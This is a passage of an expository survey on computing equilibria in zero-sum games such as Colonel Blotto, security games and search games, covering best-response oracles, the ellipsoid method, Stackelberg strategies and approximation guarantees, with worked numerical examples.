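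The flow trick does not work for the matching duel, because the perfect matching polytope has no short linear description, even with extra variables. The method of Immorlica and colleagues therefore cannot solve this duel in polynomial time, but the oracle method can.

Later work on the ranking duel took up other questions. Immorlica and colleagues had left open whether competition makes the rankings better or worse for users. *Price of Competition and Dueling Games* (2016) found that equilibrium quality in a generalised ranking duel is at least 0.25 times the best possible. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) describes the earlier equilibrium algorithms as too slow for practical use and gives a faster, learning-based one for the basic ranking duel.

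### Payoffs that marginals cannot express

Many accounts of Colonel Blotto, including the abstract by Ahmadinejad and colleagues, give the aim as winning a majority of the battlefields, as in an election decided by districts. Their algorithm instead maximises the expected number of battlefields won, possibly with weights. The reduction fails for the majority objective because marginals do not determine the probability of winning a majority.

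Suppose two colonels have three troops each and three battlefields, and the opponent plays (0, 1, 2). Compare two mixed strategies:

- strategy P chooses (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1) with probability 1/3 each;
- strategy Q chooses (0, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 2) with probability 1/3 each.

Under both P and Q, every battlefield gets 0, 1 or 2 troops with probability 1/3 each, so their marginal vectors are identical. Both win one battlefield on average. The three plans in P win none, two and one, so P gains a majority a third of the time, while Q never does because each of its plans wins exactly one. The probability of gaining a majority therefore cannot be written as a function of the marginals, bilinear or otherwise.

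Changing how battlefield payoffs are combined can even remove the equilibrium. Afiouni and colleagues proved that there may be no equilibrium when both players allocate troops and the payoff is the lowest expected payoff on any battlefield. For example, suppose an attacker and a defender each have one troop for two battlefields, and a battlefield pays the defender −1 if the attacker arrives and the defender does not. If the defender has to commit to probabilities first, the best choice is half and half. The attacker then picks one battlefield for certain, and the lowest expected payoff is −½. If the attacker commits first, half and half is again best, but the defender also plays half and half, and each battlefield has an expected payoff of −¼. Because these two values differ, no pair of strategies is an equilibrium. They differ because the minimum of two bilinear functions is not linear in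 the attacker's probabilities, so the attacker can lose by randomising against a fixed defender strategy.

Large zero-sum games are hard to solve exactly if nothing is assumed about the structure of their payoffs. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, studies payoff matrices given only as a circuit that takes a row and a column and outputs the entry. Computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

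The reduction also depends on the game being zero-sum. Ahmadinejad and colleagues note that if the two colonels' payoffs on a battlefield need not be opposites, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two battlefields. Any two-player game can be written in this form. The row player gets one troop fewer than there are rows, and the column player gets one fewer than there are columns. The number of troops each sends to battlefield 1 then picks out a row and a column, and the rest go to battlefield 2, which is worth nothing. The payoffs on battlefield 1 can be any pair of matrices, so solving this Blotto game solves the original game. Each player has only a short list of plans, so best responses are trivial to compute, but this does not make an equilibrium easy to find.

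### When troops are divisible

In the continuous version of Blotto, players divide a budget such as money or time and can send any amount to each battlefield. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, show that rounding the amounts to a grid and solving the discrete game can fail, however fine the grid is.

Their example has two battlefields worth ½ each, a tie splits the value of a battlefield, and players A and B have budgets of 1 and 2/3. Divide the budgets into small units so that A has 3q units and B has 2q, for any whole number q of at least 3. Each player spends everything, so the amount sent to battlefield 1 determines the plan. B sends 0, q or 2q units there, with probability 1/3 each. A uses these probabilities:

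| A's units on battlefield 1 | q − 1 | q + 1 | 2q | 2q + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

On the grid this is an exact equilibrium, in which A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. Now consider how B fares with amounts close to q:

- With q − 1 units on battlefield 1 and q + 1 on battlefield 2, B ties A's bid of q − 1 on battlefield 1. On battlefield 2, B wins whenever A sent 2q or 2q + 1 units to battlefield 1. The payoff is ½ · (1/6 + 1/2) = 1/3.
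- With q units on each, B beats the bid of q − 1 outright. But A now has q units on battlefield 2 with probability 1/3, and what was a win there becomes a tie. The payoff is ½ · (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 1/3.
- With q − ½ and q + ½ units, which the grid forbids, B wins in all of these cases. The payoff is ½ · (1/3 + 1/2) = 5/12.

The gain is 5/12 − 1/3 = 1/12 of the total value and does not depend on q. The payoff jumps at a tie, so a tiny extra amount can raise it a lot. On the grid the smallest extra amount is a whole unit, which here loses as much on one battlefield as it gains on the other. Some other equilibrium of the same grid game might be nearly stable in the continuous game, but a solver for the discrete game need not return it.

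Some continuous games have an exact equilibrium that can be found without a grid. Scale the budgets so that A has 1 and B has b, with b at most 1, and let the battlefield values vᵢ add up to 1. Suppose A's bid on battlefield i is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2vᵢ. If B bids y there, with y no larger than 2vᵢ, B wins with probability y/(2vᵢ) and earns y/2 on average. Each unit of B's budget therefore earns at most ½, so B can't earn more than b/2 in total. A similar calculation limits A to 1 − b/2 if B bids zero with probability 1 − b and otherwise bids uniformly between 0 and 2vᵢ. These bids respect the budgets on average, but in a legal strategy they must add up to the budget in every draw, so the bids on different battlefields have to depend on each other. Earlier work had proved that this is possible exactly when no battlefield is worth more than b/2. Bichler and Ghosh sample such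 bids exactly, in time proportional to the number of battlefields. In the grid example, b/2 is 1/3 and the battlefields are worth ½, so this construction does not apply.

The game in which budgets hold only on average is called General Lotto. Ahmadinejad and colleagues solved a version with whole numbers, where each player picks a probability distribution over 0, 1, 2, … with a given mean. This game has infinitely many pure strategies, so they first proved a limit on the numbers that an equilibrium can use. If the higher number wins and the larger of the two means is b, the limit is 32b + 5, or 645 for a mean of 20. The strategy polytope is then simple, because its only constraints are that the probabilities are non-negative, add up to 1 and have the given mean.

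Bichler and Ghosh give a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for continuous Blotto with arbitrary budgets and values. For any ε, it finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than an ε fraction of the total value by deviating, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the length of the input. The scheme first merges small battlefields, then treats the two players separately, looking for a strategy for each that leaves the opponent as little as possible.

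Suppose first that a player uses only finitely many bids on each battlefield. The result of an opposing bid then depends only on which of those bids it ties or exceeds, so on each battlefield the opponent need only consider matching one of them or going just above it. A combination of these choices is feasible if the chosen bids add up to no more than the opponent's budget. If the opponent goes just above any of them, the sum must be strictly less than the budget, and any remainder, however small, is then enough to cover the increases. The scheme therefore includes moves such as q − ½ in the example, which a grid leaves out.

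Next, the scheme has to decide which bids to allow. Each bid in a nearly optimal strategy can be rounded down to the nearest of about 1/ε levels, spaced so that each step between levels covers an equal share of the probability on that battlefield. Rounding down never breaks the budget, and it changes the opponent's payoff by at most a multiple of ε. The nearly optimal strategy is unknown, but its rounded bids can be replaced by fractions with bounded denominators without changing how they compare with each other and with the budgets. It is therefore enough to allow every fraction with a denominator up to that bound.

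The resulting finite game is far too large to list. The scheme solves it approximately with multiplicative weights, a learning method that repeatedly shifts probability towards choices that have done well, and a dynamic programme that selects allocations within the budget. Selecting an allocation is a knapsack problem (finding the most valuable selection under a limit), much like the best response in discrete Blotto. The scheme returns a strategy that draws uniformly from a list of complete allocations, so every draw is legal.

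Bichler and Ghosh bound the number of bit operations, up to logarithmic factors, by the input length plus N³/ε⁶, where N is the smaller of 1/ε and the number of battlefields. With more than 1/ε battlefields, halving the permitted error ε can multiply the second term by 512. The scheme also requires each battlefield to be worth the same to both players.

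## Security games: equilibrium computation is exactly as hard as best responding, 2016

The reduction in the previous section turns best-response routines into an equilibrium algorithm, but does not show that the routines are necessary. Some other method might find the equilibrium of a game whose best responses are hard to compute. In *The Mysteries of Security Games*, Xu (2016) proved that, for a family of games about guarding targets, any fast method that solves them for all payoffs yields a fast best-response routine.

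### Targets and covers

A security game has a defender, an attacker and n targets, such as airport terminals or flights. The defender assigns guards, and the set of targets covered by a feasible assignment is called a cover. The covers are the defender's pure strategies, and together they form the set system E. The attacker picks one target i, and both players' payoffs depend only on i and whether a guard covers it. The defender gets rᵢ if target i is covered and cᵢ if not, where rᵢ > cᵢ. The attacker gets ζᵢ if it is covered and ρᵢ if not, where ρᵢ > ζᵢ.

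Write xᵢ for the probability that the defender covers target i and yᵢ for the probability that the attacker picks it. The defender's expected payoff is

Σ yᵢcᵢ + Σ xᵢyᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ),

so a marginal vector of n numbers is enough to determine it. The strategy polytope P is the convex hull of the covers, written as vectors of zeros and ones. Against a fixed attack y, the defender's best response is the cover with the largest total weight, where target i has weight wᵢ = yᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ). These weights are never negative.

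Xu shows that many deployed or proposed systems fit this model and differ only in E:

| Setting | Feasible covers | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport | any k targets | take the k largest weights |
| Police who can reach only some targets | matchings of officers to targets | maximum-weight bipartite matching |
| Patrol boats protecting moving ferries | points on k paths through a grid of places and times | minimum-cost flow |
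| Air marshals flying tours of several flights | unions of tours | maximum coverage |
| Passenger screening that needs several machines per check | sets of checks within the machines' capacities | packing |

In a small instance, one guard can protect one of three targets worth 3, 2 and 1. If the attacker hits an unguarded target, the defender loses its worth and the attacker gains the same amount. Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything. If the guard stands at the three targets with probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0), the defender's expected loss is 0.4 · 3 = 1.2 from an attack on the first target, 0.6 · 2 = 1.2 on the second and 1 on the third, so it is at most 1.2.

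Suppose the attacker picks the targets with probabilities (0.4, 0.6, 0). With no guard, the defender would lose 0.4 · 3 + 0.6 · 2 = 2.4 on average. The guard saves 1.2 at either of the first two targets and nothing at the third, so the expected loss is at least 1.2 wherever the guard goes. The two strategies form an equilibrium with an expected loss of 1.2.

A uniform attack does less damage. It gives the targets weights 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so the best-response oracle assigns the guard to the first target, which cuts the expected loss from 2 to 1.

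### From best responses to an equilibrium

In a zero-sum security game, the attacker's optimal strategy solves the linear programme

minimise Σ cᵢyᵢ + s subject to Σ yᵢ = 1, y ≥ 0, and s ≥ Σ (rᵢ − cᵢ)yᵢ for every cover, summing over the targets in it.

The first part of the objective is the defender's payoff without any guards, and s is the most that guards can add. The programme has n + 1 variables and one constraint for every cover.

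To separate a candidate (y, s), an algorithm first checks that y is a probability distribution, then calls the oracle to find the heaviest cover at weights (rᵢ − cᵢ)yᵢ. If that cover weighs at most s, all the constraints hold. Otherwise, that cover's constraint is violated. In the instance above, the uniform attack with s = 0.8 fails because guarding the first target adds 1, which exceeds s, and the oracle supplies the cut 3y₁ ≤ s. With this separation procedure, the ellipsoid method solves the programme in polynomial time.

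The dual is the defender's maximin programme. As in Blotto, the covers returned by the oracle are enough for an optimal mixture. In the instance, adding 0.6 times 3y₁ ≤ s to 0.4 times 2y₂ ≤ s gives 1.8y₁ + 0.8y₂ ≤ s. The objective, −3y₁ − 2y₂ − y₃ + s, is therefore at least −1.2y₁ − 1.2y₂ − y₃, which is at least −1.2. The multipliers 0.6 and 0.4 are the guard's probabilities.

This reduction is simpler than the one for Blotto. Since the attacker has only n pure strategies, it needs no membership test for a complicated polytope, and a single ellipsoid run is enough. The oracle also never receives a negative weight.

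### From equilibria back to best responses

For the reverse direction, assume an algorithm that computes the value of every zero-sum security game over a fixed E. The goal is to find the heaviest cover for given weights wᵢ ≥ 0. Xu's proof uses the algorithm as a membership test for a polytope and then optimises over that polytope.

Given a vector x with entries between 0 and 1, consider the zero-sum game with rewards rᵢ = 1 − xᵢ and costs cᵢ = −xᵢ. These are legitimate payoffs, because rᵢ − cᵢ = 1. If the defender plays a strategy with marginal vector x′, an attack on target i gives the defender

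x′ᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − (1 − x′ᵢ)xᵢ = x′ᵢ − xᵢ.

The attacker picks the target where this difference is smallest, so the value of the game is non-negative exactly when some x′ in P dominates x, meaning that x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i.

This does not quite test membership in P. If the single guard must always cover a target, the coverage probabilities add up to 1, so (0.5, 0.3, 0) is not in P. But (0.6, 0.4, 0) is in P and dominates it, so the value is still non-negative. No choice of payoffs fixes this, because extra coverage never hurts the defender.

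Xu instead enlarges the polytope. Let P⁺ be the convex hull of all covers and all their subsets, whether or not guards could actually produce those subsets. A non-negative vector x lies in P⁺ exactly when some x′ in P dominates it:

- If x is a mixture of subsets, replace each subset by a cover that contains it. No coordinate falls, and the result is in P.
- If x′ in P dominates x, draw a cover from a mixture that produces x′. Whenever it contains target i, delete i with probability 1 − xᵢ/x′ᵢ. The result is a mixture of subsets with marginal vector x.

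Solving one game therefore decides whether x lies in P⁺.

Xu's own test game uses ratios where the one above uses differences. It sets rᵢ = 1/xᵢ and cᵢ = 0 if xᵢ is positive, and rᵢ = 2 and cᵢ = 1 if xᵢ is zero. An attack on target i then gives the defender x′ᵢ/xᵢ or 1 + x′ᵢ, and the value is at least 1 exactly when some x′ dominates x. With one guard and three targets, the two games agree:

| x | Value with differences | Value with ratios | In P⁺? |
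|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.03 | 1.11 | yes |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) | −0.10 | 0.77 | no |

When every xᵢ is positive, the value of the ratio game is the factor by which x must be scaled to reach the boundary of P⁺. Finding this factor otherwise takes a binary search along a ray.

To optimise with this membership test, the algorithm also needs an interior point. The origin, which represents the empty set, is only a corner of P⁺, so the algorithm tests each unit vector and discards any target that no cover includes. The average of the origin and the remaining unit vectors is an interior point. The ellipsoid method can then maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ over P⁺.

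The method returns a corner of P⁺, which is a cover or a subset of one. This corner has the same weight as the heaviest cover, since adding targets never lowers the weight, but it may be infeasible. For example, if air marshals fly only round trips and all the weight is on the outbound flight, the method may return the outbound flight alone.

Scaling the weights to whole numbers and then adding 1/(2n) to each prevents this. Every weight is then positive, so an incomplete subset always weighs less than the cover it came from, and the optimum must be a cover. The additions total at most ½ for any cover, while covers with different scaled weights differed by at least 1 before the additions. The cover that the method finds is therefore also heaviest under the original weights.

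### What the theorem assumes

The proof solves polynomially many games that share E but have different payoffs, which the optimiser chooses as it runs. The theorem therefore concerns the games over E as a class, and a particular game can be easy to solve even when best responses are hard to compute.

In an example from Xu, the targets are the edges of a complete graph, and each of k guards stands at a vertex and covers all the edges that meet there. The defender gets 1 for covering the attacked edge and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, placing the guards at k random vertices is optimal. With 10 vertices and 3 guards, any placement covers 24 of the 45 edges, so the value of the game is 24/45. But if the attacker targets only some of the edges, those edges can form any graph, and finding the best k vertices against that attack is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

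The equivalence also applies only to non-negative weights. Suppose the feasible covers are the vertex covers of a graph, the sets of vertices that touch every edge. The defender can always choose all the vertices, so both the game and the best response to any attack are trivial. Optimising with negative weights would mean finding a small vertex cover, which is NP-hard. The Blotto reduction would not work on this game, because its membership test can send the defender's routine weights of either sign.

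Finally, coverage must be additive, meaning that each target contributes its own weight regardless of which other targets the defender covers. The attacker hits one target from a list short enough to write out.

### When the defender commits first

An attacker who watches a building for months may learn how often guards visit it without knowing where they will be tomorrow. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker observes it and plays a best response. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the attacker picks the one the defender prefers. This rule only ensures that an optimum exists, because the defender can usually break a tie in their own favour with a tiny change of strategy.

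Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, illustrate the advantage of commitment with this game, in which the first number is the row player's payoff:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

U is always better than D for the row player, so if the players move simultaneously, the only equilibrium is (U, L) and the row player gets 2. If the row player commits to D, the column player prefers R and the row player gets 3. If the row player commits to playing U and D with probability ½ each, the column player is indifferent between L and R, and the row player gets 3.5.

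In a security game, the defender can solve one linear programme for each target k and keep the best result:

maximise cₖ + xₖ(rₖ − cₖ) subject to x ∈ P and ρₖ − xₖ(ρₖ − ζₖ) ≥ ρᵢ − xᵢ(ρᵢ − ζᵢ) for every i ≠ k.

The constraints make k the attacker's best choice. If λᵢ ≥ 0 are their multipliers, separation for the dual means finding the heaviest cover when target i has weight λᵢ(ρᵢ − ζᵢ) and target k has weight

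(rₖ − cₖ) − (ρₖ − ζₖ) Σ λᵢ.

That last weight can be negative, since extra coverage at k may drive the attacker elsewhere. If every subset of a feasible patrol is feasible, as Korzhyk and his co-authors assume, guards can always leave out a target. The algorithm can then handle a negative weight by setting it to zero, finding the heaviest cover and removing k from it.

Xu states the Stackelberg equivalence for every set system, but it can fail without some such assumption. Suppose there are n ordinary targets and one special target. The defender can either cover everything or send out n/3 patrols, each covering three ordinary targets from a given list of triples. Against any known attack, covering everything is a best response. The attacker gets 1 at the special target if it is uncovered and −1 if it is covered, and gets 2n at an uncovered ordinary target and 0 at a covered one. The defender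 gets at least 10 from an attack on the special target and at most 1 from any other attack.

- If some n/3 triples cover all the ordinary targets, the defender commits to them. The attacker gets 1 at the special target and 0 elsewhere, so the defender gets 10.
- If no n/3 triples do, let q be the probability that the defender covers everything. The other plans each miss an ordinary target, so some ordinary target is uncovered with probability at least (1 − q)/n. Attacking it pays at least 2 − 2q, compared with 1 − 2q at the special target. The defender gets at most 1.

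Computing the Stackelberg strategy thus decides whether the triples can cover everything, which is NP-hard, even though every best response is trivial to compute. The other direction of Xu's theorem holds for any set system, because a Stackelberg algorithm also solves zero-sum games.

### When the players move simultaneously

If the attacker can't observe the defender, a Nash equilibrium is the more natural prediction. Finding one is hard in general two-player games, but in security games the problem reduces to solving a zero-sum game. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) replaces the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. The attacker's payoffs stay the same, so the attacker's best responses do too. The defender's best responses depend only on the ratios between the weights yᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ), which become yᵢ(ρᵢ − ζᵢ) in the new game. Multiplying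 each yᵢ by (rᵢ − cᵢ)/(ρᵢ − ζᵢ), then normalising, restores the old ratios. So (x, y) is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when x and the rescaled y are an equilibrium of the zero-sum game.

It follows that equilibria are interchangeable, as they are in zero-sum games. Any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker. The attacker gets the same payoff in all of them, but the defender may not. Suppose one guard protects one of two targets, with these payoffs:

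| | Target 1 covered | Target 1 uncovered | Target 2 covered | Target 2 uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacker | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In every equilibrium the guard stays at target 1, and the attacker gets a payoff of 1 at either target. The attacker can pick target 1 with any probability from 2/3 to 1, and the defender's payoff equals that probability.

Finding the equilibrium that is best for one player is NP-hard in general two-player games. Xu proved that in security games the defender's best and worst equilibria are both as easy to compute as a best response. The algorithm first computes one equilibrium strategy x̃ for the defender. By interchangeability, the attacker's equilibrium strategies are exactly those y for which x̃ and y are best responses to each other. Requiring x̃ to be a best response to y gives one inequality for every cover, and one call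 to the best-response oracle checks them all, so these y form a polytope with a separation oracle. On that polytope, the defender's payoff is the payoff of x̃ against y, which is linear in y, so the ellipsoid method can maximise or minimise it.

If every subset of a patrol is feasible, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues proved. A defender who does not know whether anyone is watching can then safely play it. Air marshals can't leave out half of a round trip, though. In one example, a single marshal flies either a first or a second pair of flights:

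| | Flight 1 covered | Flight 1 uncovered | Flight 2 covered | Flight 2 uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 | 9 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Flights 3 and 4, the second pair, are never worth attacking. In a simultaneous game the marshal therefore always flies the first pair, the attacker chooses flight 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who can commit sends the marshal on the first pair only half the time. Flights 1 and 2 are then each worth 3.5 to the attacker, who chooses flight 1 by the tie-breaking rule, and the defender gets 9.5.

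### Easy and hard set systems

The theorem implies that solving a security game is as hard as finding the heaviest cover in E, a problem whose complexity is often already known. Games are solvable in polynomial time when E is a matroid, because a greedy algorithm finds the heaviest cover, and when best responses are matchings or flows. They are NP-hard when finding the heaviest cover is a knapsack, packing or general coverage problem.

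Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr had worked out the cases in which each guard can cover a small group of targets at once:

| | Single targets | Pairs (one outbound, one return) | Any pairs | Triples or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable guards | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Guards with different options | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hardness results hold even for zero-sum games. For interchangeable guards and arbitrary pairs, the best response reduces to maximum-weight matching, and the 2010 algorithm already used that matching problem as a separation oracle for the dual.

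When guards have different options, a programme based on marginals can fail with only four targets, A, B, C and D. One guard covers either A and B or C and D, and another covers either A and D or B and C. If each guard chooses each option with probability ½, the probabilities add up to 1 at every target, so the programme treats every target as fully covered. But any pair of choices covers one target twice and misses another, so the best coverage probability that can be guaranteed for every target is ¾.

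In 2014 Xu and colleagues had shown that best responses are NP-hard in zero-sum games where patrols move through space and time, but had left open whether the equilibrium is hard too. The equivalence implies that it is. In games where a guard at a vertex also protects the neighbouring vertices, finding a best response is a version of the dominating set problem. Jiarui Gan and colleagues had proved that the Stackelberg strategy is hard to find in these games, and Xu's theorem extends this to the zero-sum case.

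### Several kinds of attacker

The theorem assumes that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. In a Bayesian security game, the attacker has one of several types, each with its own payoffs and a known probability. The Stackelberg method would then need a linear programme for every combination of targets the types might choose, which means 10²⁰ programmes for 10 targets and 20 types.

Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016), in *Catcher-Evader Games*, proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard even if the defender can cover any r targets, so that a best response is the r targets with the largest weights. Their proof encodes a logical formula, with one target for each variable and one for its negation. Covering a target with certainty marks that literal as false. Some attacker types punish a defender who covers both a variable and its negation, and others punish one who covers every literal in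 a clause.

It is still open whether a Nash equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, even for a defender who can cover any r targets (Conitzer, 2026, *Open problem*). Different types have different stakes, so no single rescaling makes the game zero-sum. Li and colleagues gave an algorithm that needed few iterations in experiments, but they could prove only an exponential bound. Stackelberg strategies are harder to find than Nash equilibria here, whereas they are easier to find in two-player games written out in full.

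### Groups of targets and paths

If the attacker can hit several targets and their values interact, the coverage probability of each target is not enough to determine the expected payoff. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, measure the value of a network by the sum of the squares of the sizes of its connected components. In their 20-node example, removing either of two particular nodes reduces this value by 39, but removing both reduces it by 238. The expected payoff from attacking both nodes therefore depends on the probability that the defender leaves both unprotected.

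Wang and Shroff add a variable for each group of targets that matters, and prove an equivalence for the enlarged problem when the attacker can hit at most a fixed number of targets. The oracle must then find the best cover when groups carry weights, which can be much harder over the same E. If the defender can cover any k targets and only single targets carry weights, sorting the targets by weight gives the best cover. With weights on pairs, the problem includes finding the k vertices of a graph with the most edges among them, which is NP-hard.

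Network interdiction, in which the defender places checkpoints on edges and the attacker chooses a path, falls outside Xu's theorem for a similar reason. Suppose there are two routes, one using edges a and b and the other using c and d, and the defender has two checkpoints. If the defender covers {a, b} or {c, d} with equal probability, the attacker is stopped half the time. If the defender covers {a, c} or {b, d} with equal probability, the attacker is always stopped. Every edge has a checkpoint with probability ½ in both cases, so edge probabilities do not determine the payoff. They would determine it if the defender had only one checkpoint, because the chance of stopping a path would then be the sum of the probabilities on its edges.

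*Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which both players choose paths. If the attacker pays a fine at every encounter, the total is a sum over pairs of edges, so the payoff is bilinear in the edge probabilities and a linear programme of polynomial size finds an equilibrium. If the first encounter ends the game, finding an equilibrium and finding a best response are both NP-hard.

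In one of their examples, the attacker goes up or down at two successive points, while the defender chooses up or down once and keeps to it. An attacker who makes two independent fair choices meets the defender once on average, as does one who tosses a coin once and repeats the result. But the first attacker meets the defender at least once with probability ¾, and the second with probability ½. When the first encounter ends the game, the second strategy is the attacker's only equilibrium strategy, but it has the same edge probabilities as the first.

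## When the best response is only approximate, 2011 to 2026

In security games, if computing a best response is NP-hard, so is computing an equilibrium. But many NP-hard best-response problems have fast algorithms that find near-optimal solutions, and a player may accept a strategy with close to the equilibrium payoff.

An oracle with additive error ε returns a reply whose payoff is at most ε below the best. An oracle with factor α ≤ 1 returns a reply that earns at least α times the best payoff. For costs, α ≥ 1 and the reply costs at most α times the minimum. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't affect an additive guarantee, but it can change a multiplicative one. For example, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, adding 100 to each means that every reply earns at least 99 per cent of the best payoff.

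### Additive error

Immorlica and colleagues needed an approximate oracle for their compression duel. Each player builds a binary tree whose leaves are the symbols of an alphabet, and the player whose tree has a randomly drawn symbol nearer the root wins. A binary tree with leaves at depths d₁, …, dₙ exists exactly when 2^(−d₁) + … + 2^(−dₙ) is at most 1, so a best response chooses one depth for each symbol within that limit. This is a knapsack problem in which giving a symbol depth j has weight 2^(−j) and value equal to the symbol's probability times the chance that j beats the opponent's depth for that symbol, with a tie counting half. The problem has a fast algorithm for any fixed relative error. Since the total payoff is at most 1, a relative error of ε is also an additive error of at most ε.

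Their general theorem assumes such an oracle for each player and produces strategies that secure the value of the game for both players up to a small error. This error grows with the cube root of the oracle's error ε and polynomially with the number of coordinates. With 100 coordinates per player and matrix entries between −1 and 1, their bound guarantees a final error of 0.01 only if ε is below 10⁻¹⁸. The method uses no-regret learning instead of the ellipsoid method. The oracle returns only valid strategies, so any average of its outputs is a valid mixed strategy.

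Ahmadinejad and colleagues kept the ellipsoid method, and their guarantee covers only payoffs. Their approximate oracle may miss an inequality that the point violates by a distance of less than ε, so the method can stop at a vector x slightly outside the strategy polytope. Some true strategy x′ lies within ε of x, and moving from x to x′ changes the payoff against any opposing strategy by at most εβ, where β is the larger of 1 and the sum of the absolute values of the payoff matrix's entries. An oracle with error ε/β therefore gives the equilibrium payoff to within ε. In Blotto with 20 troops and 10 battlefields, β is at most 4,410 if each battlefield's payoff is between −1 and 1, so an oracle error of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ is enough for a payoff accuracy of 0.01.

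Knowing x does not tell the player how to play x′. In the game with two troops and two battlefields, x(1, 1) + x(2, 0) + x(2, 2) equals 1 for every mixed strategy and 2 for the impostor. The sum is 1.01 for a vector that is 99 per cent the pure strategy of sending one troop to each battlefield and 1 per cent the impostor. An oracle with a tolerance of 0.02 may accept this vector, and the decomposition into pure strategies then fails, because no mixed strategy has these marginals.

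### A player with few strategies against a player with many

Multiplicative error is easier to handle when one player's strategies are few enough to list. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2018) studies such games. Typically, a Hider puts an object, such as a bomb, in one of n boxes, each with a known search cost, and a Searcher opens the boxes in some order until the object is found. The Searcher has up to n! pure strategies, but the Hider has only n.

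Let C(i, j) be the Searcher's total cost when the object is in box i and the Searcher uses order j. The Hider's programme is

maximise V subject to Σ xᵢ C(i, j) ≥ V for every order j, Σ xᵢ = 1, x ≥ 0.

To test a point (x, V), the algorithm first checks that x is a probability distribution, then calls the oracle, which returns a reply j whose expected cost against x is at most α times the least possible. If that cost is below V, the constraint for j is violated and serves as a cut. Otherwise the algorithm accepts the point, which may be infeasible. But since the oracle's reply costs at least V, every order costs at least V/α, so (x, V/α) is feasible.

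Suppose there are two boxes, which cost 1 and 2 to open:

| | Object in box 1 | Object in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open box 1 first | 1 | 3 |
| Open box 2 first | 3 | 2 |

At equilibrium the Hider uses box 2 with probability 2/3, the Searcher opens it first with probability 2/3, and the expected cost is 7/3. A crude oracle might always return the order that opens box 1 first. At worst, this order costs 3 when the other costs 2, so the oracle has an approximation factor of 1.5. With this oracle, the method accepts V = 3 with the object certain to be in box 2, which is infeasible because opening box 2 first costs only 2. Reducing V to 3/1.5 = 2 makes the point feasible.

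Hellerstein and colleagues prove that both players still get α-optimal strategies. Let V* be the true value and V′ the largest V that the method accepts in its binary search. Every cut is a real constraint of the programme, so the method never rejects an attainable V, and V′ is at least V*. The Hider's strategy guarantees at least V′/α, and so at least V*/α.

For the Searcher, the algorithm solves the game restricted to the orders that the oracle returned as cuts, which is small enough to write out. The ellipsoid run would have been the same if no other orders existed, so V′ is also at least the value of this restricted game. The Hider's guarantee of V′/α cannot exceed V*, so V′ is at most αV*. The Searcher's restricted strategy therefore keeps the payoff to at most αV*. In the example, the Searcher always opens box 1 first, which keeps the payoff to at most 3, within the bound of 1.5 · 7/3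 = 3.5.

For plain boxes, the Searcher's exact best response is to open them in decreasing order of xᵢ/cᵢ, the probability divided by the cost. If some boxes can be opened only after others, finding the best response is NP-hard. It is the same problem as ordering jobs on a machine to minimise the weighted sum of their finishing times, which several algorithms solve to within a factor of 2. Hellerstein and colleagues use this to obtain strategies within a factor of 2 of optimal for both players. The same factor holds when the cost of opening a set of boxes has diminishing returns. In another game, the Searcher inspects any set of places within a budget and, if the Hider is at an inspected place i, catches him with probability pᵢ. Finding the best response in this game is a knapsack problem, so both players' strategies can come as close to optimal as desired.

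Other search games have no known efficient oracle. Hellerstein and colleagues did not know the complexity of computing the lowest-cost search order for finding both of two objects that the Hider has placed in boxes according to a known joint distribution. They compute with multiplicative weights instead of the ellipsoid method.

### Why negative weights are a problem

The Hider's polytope has a short description, so the method above needs no membership test. In Blotto and similar games, the membership test asks the oracle to optimise weights of either sign, and a multiplicative guarantee then breaks down. Suppose a player must take exactly one of two items, and the oracle promises at least half of the best weight:

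| Weights | Half of the best | Replies that meet the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 101 and 100 | 50.5 | either item |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | the first item |
| −1 and −2 | −0.5 | none |

All three rows describe the same choice, since subtracting a constant from both weights does not change which item is better. But any reply meets the guarantee in one row, only the optimum meets it in another, and no reply meets it in the third.

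An oracle that kept its approximation factor whenever the maximum was positive could be used to find an exact optimum. After each call, we subtract the weight of the returned item from both weights and call the oracle again. Each call at least halves the distance to the optimum, so a modest number of calls finds it. The method also works in Blotto, because every plan sends exactly one number of troops to battlefield 1, so subtracting a constant from all the weights there lowers the value of every plan equally. If exact best responses are NP-hard in a game with this property, no polynomial-time oracle can have such a guarantee unless P = NP. The 1981 equivalence therefore does not carry over unchanged to approximation algorithms.

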